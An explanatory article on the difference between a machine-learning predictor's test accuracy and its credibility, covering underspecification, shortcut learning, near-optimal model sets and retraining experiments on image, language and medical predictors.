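# Credibility and accuracy as distinct properties of a trained predictor

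## What do accuracy and credibility mean for a trained predictor?

In machine learning, a predictor is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as the name of the animal in it. A training algorithm adjusts the function until its outputs fit a collection of labelled examples. The predictor's accuracy is the share of its outputs that are correct on inputs from a stated source. The predictor is credible if it meets the requirements that make it trustworthy for a stated use, and an accuracy test usually does not check all of those requirements. For example, a predictor can score well on the test but lack credibility because its correct answers depend on a feature that will be missing from the inputs when people use it.

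### Accuracy as an average

Training examples are drawn from a training distribution, P, which produces inputs with their correct labels and determines how often each kind of input appears. For cow photographs, P might be whatever visitors upload to one website. A pipeline is the whole procedure that trains and validates a predictor. It takes a sample from P, trains the predictor on a randomly chosen majority of the examples, and tests it on the rest. This is called an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test because the test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the training examples. It detects a predictor that has only memorised its training set.

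What the pipeline tries to minimise is the risk, which is the expected loss over P:

R_P(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)]

Here f is the predictor, X is an input, Y is its correct label, and (X, Y) is drawn at random from P. The loss is a penalty for the distance between the output and the label. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk R_P(f) is the error rate, and accuracy is 1 − R_P(f).

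The E in that formula is an average, so it can hide poor performance on rare inputs. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 95% of the photographs in P show the cow on grass and 5% show it on a beach. Predictor A recognises the cow in 99% of the grass photographs and 20% of the beach ones, so its accuracy is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 95.05%. Predictor B recognises 95% of each kind. A test on 10,000 held-out photographs has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points at this level, far more than the 0.05-point gap between A and B. Yet on a coastal farm A would miss four cows in five. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes this failure in real image classifiers, which seem to recognise cows well but fail when the cow is not on grass.

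### Where the term comes from

The use of "credibility" for this wider property goes back to *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022). The paper starts from the premise that many applications need a predictor to encode some structure of the system it is about, as well as to predict accurately. In medical diagnosis, the structure is causal and has to hold when someone intervenes. In language processing, it depends on the task. Answering questions requires knowledge of the world, whereas a translator should preserve the meaning of a sentence without adding outside facts. Whether a predictor meets such requirements determines whether it will generalise as its users expect, and therefore, often, whether it is credible, "that is, whether it can be trusted in practice".

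An i.i.d. test does not examine that structure. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe the result as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and the ones their pipeline enforces. They call such a pipeline underspecified. It could return many predictors with practically the same test score (the near-optimal set, F*) that behave differently outside the test.

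The paper defines credibility informally and applies the word to both the predictor and its inductive biases. Other fields also use the word. Engineers who simulate medical devices have assessed the credibility of their physics-based models under a 2018 standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The overview *In silico trials* recommends the standard for such models but urges caution with machine learning. *Consensus statement on the credibility assessment of machine learning predictors* (Aldieri, Gamage and colleagues, 2025) calls for causal knowledge, rigorous measurement of error and robustness to biases, and notes that a learned predictor holds its causal knowledge only implicitly. The US drug regulator also bases credibility on evidence for one context of use. Credibility has an unrelated technical meaning in conformal prediction, a method that attaches reliability scores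 to single predictions. *Conformal Predictors for Compound Activity Prediction* (2016) explains that low credibility in this sense is a warning that the item being predicted may not resemble the training set, or that the training set was not a random sample.

### Inductive bias, shortcut, shift and contract

Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 8 will answer 16, but 14 fits just as well if the steps are 2, 4 and then 6. Both answers are consistent with the three numbers, so people choose 16 because they prefer doubling. An inductive bias is a preference of this kind, which a predictor's training leads it to rely on where the data leave the choice open. Geirhos and colleagues trace it to the network's architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation procedure.

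"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" illustrates the problem with a toy example in which a network had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. The network could therefore classify the pictures correctly by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by location. A standard fully connected network learned to use location. It scored excellently on the i.i.d. test pictures, which had the same layout, but did no better than guessing once the experimenters moved the shapes. A convolutional network could not have relied on location in this way, because its architecture applies the same filters across the whole picture.

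Location is a shortcut here, an unintended rule that gives right answers on the training distribution but fails in some conditions that matter. Shape is the intended reason, the feature the designers want the answers to depend on. The same paper gives an everyday example in which Bob learns a history chapter by rote and outscores Alice, who tried to understand it, because the multiple-choice exam tests only facts such as the number of Hannibal's elephants. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as intended depends on who is judging, though few people would hesitate to choose shape for stars and moons.

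Distribution shift, a difference between the training distribution and the conditions of use, can reveal shortcuts. Someone who learned to drive in a dry summer faces such a shift when it first snows. One classifier detected pneumonia well on X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to base its predictions partly on that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

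A contract is an explicit, falsifiable statement of how a predictor should behave. For a kitchen scale, one contract is that the reading does not depend on where the flour sits on the pan, and the stress test is to move the flour. D'Amour and colleagues take the idea from Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), who argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that all trust in an AI model is trust in some contract, and that any discussion of that trust should state which one. On this view, an i.i.d. test also checks a contract, but only the narrow one that the predictor's average performance on future draws from P will be about as good as its average on the test.

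### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists use a related distinction, from the linguist Noam Chomsky, between what speakers know about their language (competence) and what they do with it on a given occasion (performance). A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed" still knows the verb. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines, drawing on studies of infants and chimpanzees. Babies drop their toys as if gravity did not exist, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats, so poor motor control was hiding what they knew. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract to speak English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He never acquired its syntax, which made a real lack of competence the better explanation. Firestone argues that behaviour can mislead in both directions.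 Two systems can perform alike for different reasons. In an anecdote from Geirhos and colleagues, rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze were smelling the paint. Systems can also perform differently despite similar competence. Many image networks label a cat with elephant skin "elephant", but they go by shape after training on pictures whose texture doesn't indicate the category. Competence still differs from credibility, because a capacity that never shows in actual use doesn't help users.

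### Three senses of credibility

People who call a predictor credible may be talking about its behaviour, its reasons or the evidence for it. Arguments about trust go wrong when they switch from one meaning to another.

Credibility as behaviour means that the predictor keeps its contracts under the conditions of use. This is close to how Jacovi and colleagues define "trustworthy", as capable of maintaining a given contract. A predictor can fail to do this even when its accuracy looks tolerable. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave language models puzzles about people standing in a line, each in two equivalent wordings ("Amy is in front of Bob", "Bob is behind Amy"). With 1,024 people in the line, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original versions correctly, but it got both wordings right in only 56.8% of the pairs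 with two valid answers. If the contract is to answer correctly however the facts are phrased, GPT-4.1 kept it much less often than its score on the original versions suggests.

Credibility as reasons means that a predictor's answers depend on the intended features. Jacovi and colleagues compare it to trusting a doctor because she cites respectable studies. The user starts with an idea of sound reasoning for the task (for example, that the number of commas in a text should not matter), learns how the model actually reaches its output, and finds that the model's reasoning matches that idea.

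A predictor has credibility, in the sense of evidential standing, when somebody has shown enough evidence to justify trusting it. This standing can change while the predictor stays the same. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the model worse would lower the trust. Confidence inspired by an attractive interface fails this condition, even if the model is good. *Trust in AI* (2022) treats standing as a matter of degree, as the subjective likelihood that the model will fulfil a given contract, given the evidence about its behaviour.

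A predictor can have any of these without the others. A star-and-moon classifier that counts white pixels will satisfy every contract required in a setting where the shapes move but never change size, even though it has no grasp of shape. The reverse case, sound reasons with failing behaviour, occurs in language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a model that could not reply in the format required by one false-belief test (a test of whether the subject understands that other people can be mistaken), although the probabilities it assigned to alternative completions may show the relevant competence.

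A predictor's standing, meaning the grounds its users have for trusting it, is also separate from how it works. A classifier that goes by shape but has been tested only on the i.i.d. pictures behaves well for the right reasons, but its users can't know this, because a location-based classifier would have earned the same score. Evidence can also be strong over only a limited range. In Jiang and Zhai's puzzles, a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, correctly answered 99.9% of the original versions and 99.4% of the reworded ones for lines of 4 to 1,024 people. At 2,048 people, it answered 94.0% and 65.0% correctly, though the longest puzzles also differed in presentation, so length may not be the whole cause. An evaluator who had stopped at 1,024 would have had excellent grounds for trusting the model up to that length and none beyond it. Viceconti, Lanubile and colleagues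 (2025), in *Extending Credibility Assessment of In Silico Medicine Predictors to Machine Learning Predictors*, conclude that an assessment of a medical predictor holds only for the range its test sets cover, so testing has to continue after the product is on the market.

### Credible for what?

In all three senses, a predictor's credibility depends on its use. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. As an aid to diagnosis, the classifier has to work before any doctor has made that judgement, when there is no ink. But if a clinic only wanted to sort an archive of photographs that doctors had already marked, the ink would be legitimate information, and the same predictor might be credible. A change of use changes the list of contracts, the features that count as intended, and the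 tests that count as evidence.

This relativity also helps distinguish credibility from four properties that are often used in its place. The first, calibration, is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 80% of the days for which a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain. Calibration on P is also an average over P, and the ink-reading classifier could have it. Calibration is still useful. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a two-way classifier that is right half the time overall, but more often on some kinds of case than on others. Users who can identify the cases where it does better can rely on it for those, and calibrated probabilities are one way to help users identify them.

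Robustness is stability when the input changes, and whether that stability is desirable depends on the change. Geirhos and colleagues show networks that label an abstract pattern "guitar" with high certainty. Such networks generalise far beyond their training photographs, but in an unintended way. A credible predictor has to respond to the changes that matter for its use and ignore the rest. A claim of robustness therefore means little unless it specifies the change.

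Fairness is a set of contracts about how a predictor treats different people. Its formal measures include equal error rates across groups and similar treatment of similar individuals. Jacovi and colleagues point out that no solution satisfies all of the measures, so someone has to decide which one a given use calls for. A predictor can also meet the chosen measure by performing equally badly for everyone.

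Interpretability, finally, is how easily a person can follow the way a predictor reached its output. It helps people find out a predictor's reasons but does not make those reasons good. An easily readable model may turn out to base its output on the number of commas in a text. A layperson who does not know what sound reasoning looks like in the field also cannot judge a model by reading it, even if it is a small decision tree, which is about as transparent as a model can be. *Trust in AI* goes further and argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust.

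## Why does equal test accuracy leave credibility open?

A standard pipeline chooses its predictor by its i.i.d. test score. When several predictors tie, the score gives no reason to prefer any of them, even if one relies on the intended reason and the others rely on shortcuts. The argument of D'Amour and colleagues has four steps:

1. The score depends only on a predictor's behaviour averaged over the training distribution P.
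2. Many different predictors reach nearly the same average.
3. A pipeline that looks only at the score cannot choose among these predictors on any other ground.
4. The score therefore cannot show that the pipeline returned a credible one.

### The near-optimal set

Two predictors can tie because they make equally many mistakes on different inputs. They can also tie because they agree on every input that P produces and differ only on inputs that it never produces. The near-optimal set, F*, contains all the predictors that tie in either way:

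F* = {f in F : R_P(f) ≤ R_min + ε}

Here F is the set of functions the pipeline can choose from, R_min is the lowest risk any of them achieves on P, and ε is a difference too small to matter. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called much the same situation the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film, in which several coherent accounts of one event coexist. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) measures ε from the best-performing model. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) measures it from any reference model that performs satisfactorily, and leaves the size of ε to the application.

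The literature on Rashomon sets mostly compares models on inputs from P, whereas underspecification concerns their behaviour on inputs from other distributions. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, define underspecification using groups of models that have low error on the training and validation data but give different answers on inputs from another distribution. They measure it as the largest such group's share of all available models.

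Researchers usually cannot list the whole set. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) calls the task "generally intractable", so they sample the set or search it for members with a particular property. The simplest way to sample is to train the same network repeatedly from different random starting values. Teney and colleagues found that this did not always produce models that differed much, so they added a penalty that pushes the models to respond to different features. Three of the networks they trained to answer questions about photographs gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data while relying on different objects in the picture. Retraining alone can therefore make F* look more uniform than it is.

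A pipeline still has to return one member of F*, and something other than the score determines which. D'Amour and Heller mention the random seed, the order of the training data and the hardware. The members need not be equally likely to be returned, since an inductive bias may strongly favour some of them. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a paper on financial forecasting, treats the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the model during training) as an implicit prior, in effect an inductive bias that may or may not suit the users' purpose.

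The pipeline cannot identify the right predictor from the data alone. Suppose one team wants to label photographs by bird and another by habitat. In their photographs each species appears only in its own habitat, so both teams submit the same images with the same two labels. The pipeline will treat these submissions identically, although the teams need different predictors. Teney and colleagues call the missing information the underspecification gap, the difference between what a dataset provides and what the task requires. They point out that a preference for shape over colour or texture helps with birds but would be wrong for traffic signs.

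### Shape and background

A small example makes the tie exact. Two kinds of object are equally common in P. An object's shape indicates its class correctly in 95% of images, and so does the background. The two cues err independently given the class, so a misleading shape is no more likely when the background is misleading too. In 10,000 test images, the expected counts are:

| | Background right | Background wrong |
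| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape right | 9,025 | 475 |
| Shape wrong | 475 | 25 |

A predictor that follows shape gets the top row right, and one that follows the background gets the left column right. Each row or column contains 9,500 images. Combining the cues doesn't help. They agree in 9,050 images, where the best available answer is the one they agree on, which is right in 9,025. They conflict in the other 950, and each is right in 475, so any rule for settling the conflicts is right about half the time. The best possible score is 9,025 + 475 = 9,500.

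Now suppose the background becomes unrelated to the class, because people start photographing the objects anywhere. Following shape still gives 95% accuracy, but following the background gives 50%. There is a whole range of predictors between these two. Let q be the fraction of conflicts, chosen at random, in which a predictor sides with shape. Its accuracy on P is 95% whatever q is. After the change, the cues conflict in half of all images, and its accuracy becomes

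0.50 + 0.45q

A predictor that resolves conflicts at random (q = 0.5) therefore falls to 72.5% accuracy. Predictors with the same test score can have any accuracy from 50% to 95% under the new conditions.

A larger test would not separate these predictors, because their true accuracies on P are equal. But if someone recorded the background in each test photograph and looked only at the 950 conflicts, the pattern of right and wrong answers would show which cue a predictor follows. The overall score hides that pattern because it adds the two groups of 475 together. In the i.i.d. test of Geirhos and colleagues' star-and-moon pictures, shape and location never conflicted, so there was no such pattern to find.

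Apicella and colleagues distinguish predictive multiplicity from what they call decision-basis multiplicity, and the table shows both. The shape-follower and the background-follower give different answers on the 950 conflicts, which is predictive multiplicity. On the other 9,050 images, they give the same answer on different grounds, which is decision-basis multiplicity. In experiments with retrained networks, Apicella and colleagues confirmed that neither kind has to grow with the number of near-optimal models.

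### An epidemic observed too early

In the photographs, the tied predictors relied on different cues. Predictors can also tie when they share one set of equations and differ only in the numbers they put into it. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with the SIR model of an epidemic, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. If s is the susceptible share and i the infected share, then

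ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − i/D

The parameter β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and the second equation reduces to

di/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × i

Infections then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts provide an estimate of only that difference. The rate is 0.2 a day if β is 0.3 and D is 10 days (0.3 − 0.1), and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2 days (0.7 − 0.5). In both cases infections double about every three and a half days. Even after 1% of the population has caught the disease, the growth rates are 0.197 and 0.193, a gap that ordinary noise in the reports would hide. F* contains both pairs of β and D, along with every other pair that has the same value of β − 1/D.

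The later course of the epidemic depends on the product βD, the number of people whom one infected person infects in total while nearly everyone is susceptible. Epidemiologists write it R0. It is 3 for the first pair and 1.4 for the second. Infections peak when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R0, and solving the equations gives the infected share at that moment:

peak = 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0

The peak is about 30% of the population for an R0 of 3 and about 4.5% for an R0 of 1.4. A hospital planner would need to know which peak to expect, but the two models fit the early data equally well.

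The two pairs also have different implications for what a government should do. Suppose it halves everyone's contacts, which halves β. Under the first pair, the growth rate becomes 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05 a day, so the epidemic slows but continues to grow. Under the second, it becomes 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.15 a day, so the epidemic shrinks. A model that forecasts next week's infections well can therefore be badly wrong about the effect of an intervention.

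When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early infections, the forecast depended on the parameter values the fitting started from. More data of the same kind would have helped little early in the epidemic. Measuring how long patients stay infectious would settle the matter, because it gives D, and D and the growth rate together give β.

This tie is only approximate. Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2022) explain in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* that noise-free observations of an epidemic are consistent with just one pair of parameters, even before the peak. To test the effect of noise, they simulated an epidemic in a population of 10 million, with an R0 of 3 and a growth rate chosen to resemble New York City's before its lockdown in March 2020. They added random errors to the daily infections and estimated the parameters, repeating this 1,000 times. The estimates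 lay close to a line of constant growth rate, but the estimated R0 ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though the simulated data continued until more than half the population had been infected.

A formula in the same paper shows why. The gap between two epidemics with the same growth rate starts out tiny because it is proportional to the share of people infected on the first day. In the simulated city, an epidemic with an R0 of 3 and one with an R0 of 2.3 would differ after 80 days by only about 0.2% of the population. A precise enough score could in principle separate the members of this F*, but health agencies don't have data that precise in time to act on it.

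### Networks with random features

The SIR model has only two adjustable numbers, but neural networks often have more adjustable numbers than training examples, so many different settings fit the examples perfectly. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network of this kind, called a random-feature model. Its first layer uses random weights, fixed before training, to convert each input into a long list of features. Training adjusts only the last layer, which sets how much each feature counts towards the output. Drawing new first-layer weights changes the features, much as a new random seed changes an ordinary network's starting weights.

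The researchers compared predictors built from separate draws of random features. On fresh inputs from P, their errors were practically the same, because in a model this large the peculiarities of one draw average out. They then shifted all the test inputs by the same amount in one direction, chosen to increase one predictor's error as much as possible. That predictor's error rose sharply, while the error of a predictor built from another draw rose much less. Each predictor departs from the true rule in directions that depend on its own random features, and the average error over P doesn't reveal them.

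The result shows that equally accurate networks can have different weaknesses even if they have the same architecture and training data. It doesn't show that ordinary changes in the world would expose those weaknesses, since the researchers had full knowledge of the predictor and chose the shift to harm it. The true rule in their analysis was also linear, far simpler than anything an image classifier has to learn. For ordinary networks, the evidence has to come from experiments. D'Amour and Heller report that fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random seed were equally accurate on the standard test, but their accuracy diverged on some kinds of corrupted image.

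### When the best score requires the shortcut

Shape and background tied because each was right in 95% of images. If the background is instead right in 97%, a predictor that follows it scores 97%, one that follows shape still scores 95%, and no combination of the two beats 97%. A pipeline that works perfectly will now return the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, because scoring best on P conflicts with meeting the users' needs. An underspecified failure involves no such conflict. F* contains a credible predictor, but the pipeline returns another one because it can't distinguish between the two.

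Their example of structural failure is the skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink. A doctor who marks a suspicious mole may know things that the photograph doesn't show, such as how the mole has changed or how it feels, so the ink adds information about the diagnosis. A predictor that ignores the ink will therefore score worse on photographs that include it, even though diagnosis requires a predictor that works without it.

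Winkler and colleagues measured the effect of the ink in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). They tested a network trained on more than 120,000 images and approved as a medical device for the European market. The researchers photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) without ink, drew on the skin with a violet surgical marker, and photographed them again. The network correctly classified 84.1% of the moles as benign without ink but only 45.8% with it, so false alarms rose from 17 to 58. It caught 22 melanomas in the unmarked photographs and all 23 in the marked ones, as one would expect if ink simply raised its estimate of the danger. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the photographs, the network correctly classified 97.2% of the moles and still caught every melanoma.

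The lesions were the same each time, so the experiment is strong evidence that the ink changed the network's answers. It is weaker evidence about how the network came to rely on ink. Winkler and colleagues suggest only that markings "may have" been more common on the melanomas in the training images. They did not train a network to ignore ink and compare its score, which would have shown whether the best score required relying on ink. The structural reading depends on the argument that ink carries a doctor's extra knowledge.

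Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues (2025) dispute how far skin-lesion networks in general depend on such artefacts. In *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks*, they trained networks on a large public collection of lesion images, then retrained them with one medically relevant feature hidden at a time. One network reached 95.8% accuracy on the original images, 95.3% on greyscale versions and 95.0% with the lesions' borders covered. Its performance fell much further when it was given only the lesion's silhouette. Bolelli and colleagues conclude that networks learn the features dermatologists use, and that their experiments do not support the claims of strong bias in the collection.

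The experiments show that medical features are enough for a good score, but not that a network trained on the original images relies on them, because a new network was trained on each altered version. Removing colour or borders lowered the score only slightly. Networks that could not have used the same features therefore scored within a percentage point of each other, which suggests that this F* is large. The results don't contradict the marker experiment, which concerned a different network and altered the photographs directly.

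The two kinds of failure need different remedies. More data from P and better optimisation don't help with a structural failure, because they bring the pipeline closer to the shortcut. The designers have to change the data or the objective, and may have to accept a lower i.i.d. score. *Skin Deep Unlearning* does this with training methods that penalise a network for encoding a known artefact, and reports that they notably reduced the bias from surgical markings and rulers. To address an underspecified failure, the designers can add a requirement and lose almost no accuracy, since a predictor that meets it is already in F*. This is why researchers who study recidivism scores search Rashomon sets for less discriminatory models.

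Retraining with new seeds can help distinguish underspecification from structural failure. If the retrained predictors score alike but behave differently in new conditions, the pipeline is underspecified. If they all fail in the same way, the failure may be structural, but it may also come from a strong inductive bias. For example, a fully connected network could learn to use location in the star-and-moon pictures every time, even though a network that uses shape would score just as well.

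### What a score can establish

If the test images were not used to choose the predictor, the score is still a sound estimate of its average accuracy on future inputs from P, and it limits how bad the predictor can be elsewhere.

If a group of inputs makes up a share p of P and the overall error rate is e, the error rate within the group can be at most e/p. With 95% accuracy, a group that makes up half of all inputs has an error rate of at most 10%, but a group that makes up 5% could have an error rate of 100%. Real predictors can come close to this worst case. In experiments by Bolelli and colleagues, the network given only silhouettes was 91.5% accurate but detected just 6.6% of the melanomas. Melanomas made up roughly 9% of the test images, so labeling every lesion harmless would have been about as accurate.

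A similar limit applies to distribution shift. If no kind of input becomes more than k times as common as in P, the error rate can grow at most k-fold. When the background became unrelated to the class, misleading backgrounds went from 5% of images to 50%, so k was 10. The limit for every predictor that had scored 95% was therefore 10 × 5%, or 50%. The background-follower reached that limit, while the shape-follower's error stayed at 5%. If a predictor had scored 99.9%, the same shift could not have raised its error above 1%. High accuracy protects against mild shifts, but if the new conditions include inputs that P never produces, there is no finite k and the score sets no limit.

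A low score can also rule predictors out. If following shape is right in 95% of images, a predictor that scores 70% on a large test is not following shape consistently. This inference requires an independent estimate of what a credible predictor would score. If the background is right in 97% of images, ranking by score alone would eliminate the shape-following predictor that the users want.

Test accuracy cannot rank predictors with equal scores. Suppose all the predictors a pipeline returns score 95%, but 30% of them follow shape and 70% follow the background. Learning that one of them scored 95% leaves the chance that it follows shape at 30%. To raise that figure, someone has to know more about the training procedure or observe the predictor on inputs where the two cues conflict.

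Some researchers nevertheless recommend using i.i.d. scores to choose models for new conditions. Teney and colleagues reject this as a general rule and say that it needs additional assumptions. Whether accuracy on P and accuracy under shift rise together depends on the particular models and shift, so people have to measure it.

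## How differently do models with the same score behave?

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues ran one pipeline many times with small arbitrary changes to produce groups of predictors they could compare. In photographs, language and medical data alike, they found predictors with nearly equal i.i.d. scores but unequal stress-test results. The gaps were large on some stress tests and small on others, and random error in the tests could account for some of the small gaps.

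### Retraining one pipeline

The researchers train the predictor several times, each time changing something that should make no difference, usually the random seed. The seed is the number from which the computer generates the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the examples. The resulting predictors form an ensemble, a group that shares the same data, architecture and training method. The researchers confirm that the members score almost equally on the i.i.d. test, so all of them belong to the near-optimal set F*. Then they give each member the same stress tests and compare the results.

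Underspecification shows up as a spread in these stress-test results. D'Amour and colleagues compared this spread with the spread of i.i.d. scores, or with the gap between models of different designs. They also tested whether the i.i.d. score predicted the stress-test result. If it did, the predictors would not really be tied, and a pipeline could select the best one by requiring a slightly higher i.i.d. score. For this they mostly used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the predictors in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Finally, they checked whether the predictors differed systematically in how they treated some kind of input, or had only made their mistakes in different places by luck.

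A narrow spread leaves the question open, because retraining can miss much of F*.

### Image classifiers

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs and a standard test for image classifiers. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common network design, that differed only in their random seeds. They also took BiT (Big Transfer), a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection, and fine-tuned 30 copies of it, training each one further on ImageNet.

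One stress test, ImageNet-C, consists of ImageNet's test photographs with artificial damage, here at the highest intensity. The other, ObjectNet, contains new photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy of each ensemble, with the standard deviation across its members in percentage points.

| Test photographs | ResNet-50 | BiT |
| --- | --- | --- |
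| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 networks had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs. On pixelated copies of those photographs, the standard deviation of their accuracy was more than twenty times as large, and two randomly chosen networks would typically differ by 2 or 3 points. They differed far less on ObjectNet or when the brightness was altered. The training pipeline therefore determines some kinds of robustness much more tightly than others.

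The BiT networks were more accurate than the ResNet-50 networks on every test, but they weren't consistently more alike. They varied less than the ResNet-50 networks on pixelated images and more than twice as much when the contrast changed. The researchers also drew the BiT networks' starting weights for fine-tuning in three different ways, which may account for part of that variation. All 30 BiT networks shared one round of pre-training, so the figures omit any variation from repeating it.

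Ordinary accuracy was little help in choosing a robust network. For every kind of damage that D'Amour and colleagues tested, the uncertainty interval for the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under that damage included zero. ObjectNet was a partial exception. The rank correlation between ordinary accuracy and ObjectNet accuracy was 0.22 for ResNet-50, with an interval that included zero, but 0.47 for BiT, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.71. Someone choosing between two BiT networks by ordinary accuracy would have had somewhat better than even odds of picking the better one for ObjectNet.

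Pairs of ResNet-50 networks gave different answers on an average of 16% of ordinary photographs, including photographs that both networks got wrong in different ways. They disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet photographs, compared with about 25% of ordinary photographs showing the same classes of object.

### Language models and the HANS test

In natural language inference, a predictor reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him". In MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), a standard dataset for the task, entailed hypotheses tend to repeat the premise's words, so a predictor can often succeed by counting shared words and ignoring grammar.

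HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is a stress test for this shortcut and two related ones. A predictor using the lexical-overlap shortcut answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, so it wrongly infers from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor. With the subsequence shortcut, it answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, so it infers from "The doctor near the actor danced" that the actor danced. With the constituent shortcut, it answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit within the premise, so it infers from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept.

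For each shortcut, HANS contains examples where the shortcut gives the right answer and examples where it gives the wrong one. A predictor that relies entirely on the shortcuts will get all of the first kind right and all of the second kind wrong. HANS merges "contradiction" and "open" into a single answer, non-entailment, so guessing scores 50%.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They fine-tuned one pre-trained copy on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI examples. On HANS, they did well wherever the shortcuts worked. Where lexical overlap gave the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. In the simplest of those cases, the hypothesis swaps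 subject and object, so "The doctor visited the lawyer" becomes "The lawyer visited the doctor". The worst model got none of these right, the best got 66%, and the average was 19%.

No model scored above 4% on passives in the same category, such as "the doctor whom the actor paid". New seeds changed how the models handled swapped subjects but hardly affected passives, so the weakness on passives comes from the whole pipeline. Retraining until a good model appears is also unlikely to solve the problem, because even the best of the 100 models failed a third of the time on swapped subjects, a distinction that people find easy.

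McCoy and colleagues suspected that the results would vary even more if someone also repeated BERT's pre-training. D'Amour and colleagues tried this with the larger version of BERT, which has 340 million parameters. They pre-trained it five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. The resulting 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI, and the rank correlation between that score and accuracy on HANS was 0.07. Models from the same pre-training run tended to score similarly on HANS. The variance between the five groups was about five times the variance within them. A ratio near 1 would suggest that pre-training made no difference.

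MNLI scores partly predicted accuracy on at least one stress test, misspelled sentences, where the rank correlation was about 0.4. But doing well on one kind of stress test was usually a poor guide to doing well on another.

The same five pre-trained models also differed in how far they relied on gender stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues first fine-tuned them to rate how similar two sentences are, then had them rate "a doctor is walking" against "a woman is walking" and against "a man is walking". They did this for many professions and correlated the gap between the two ratings with the share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 fine-tuned models. In a second task, the models had to work out which person a pronoun referred to. Their accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the equivalent correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. An earlier study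 had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across systems of different types, so changing the random seed could affect the correlation about as much as changing the type of system.

### Medical predictors

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the stress test used a fifth. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher risk than a randomly chosen healthy one. The networks' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the i.i.d. test. Some extra variation was likely because the stress test had only 287 photographs, against 3,712 in the i.i.d. test. But a statistical test that allowed for this difference in size found only a 0.7% probability that a gap this large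 would arise by chance.

Two of these networks also had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth. A clinic with the new camera could therefore get trustworthy risk estimates from one network and misleading ones from the other, and the i.i.d. test would not have shown the difference.

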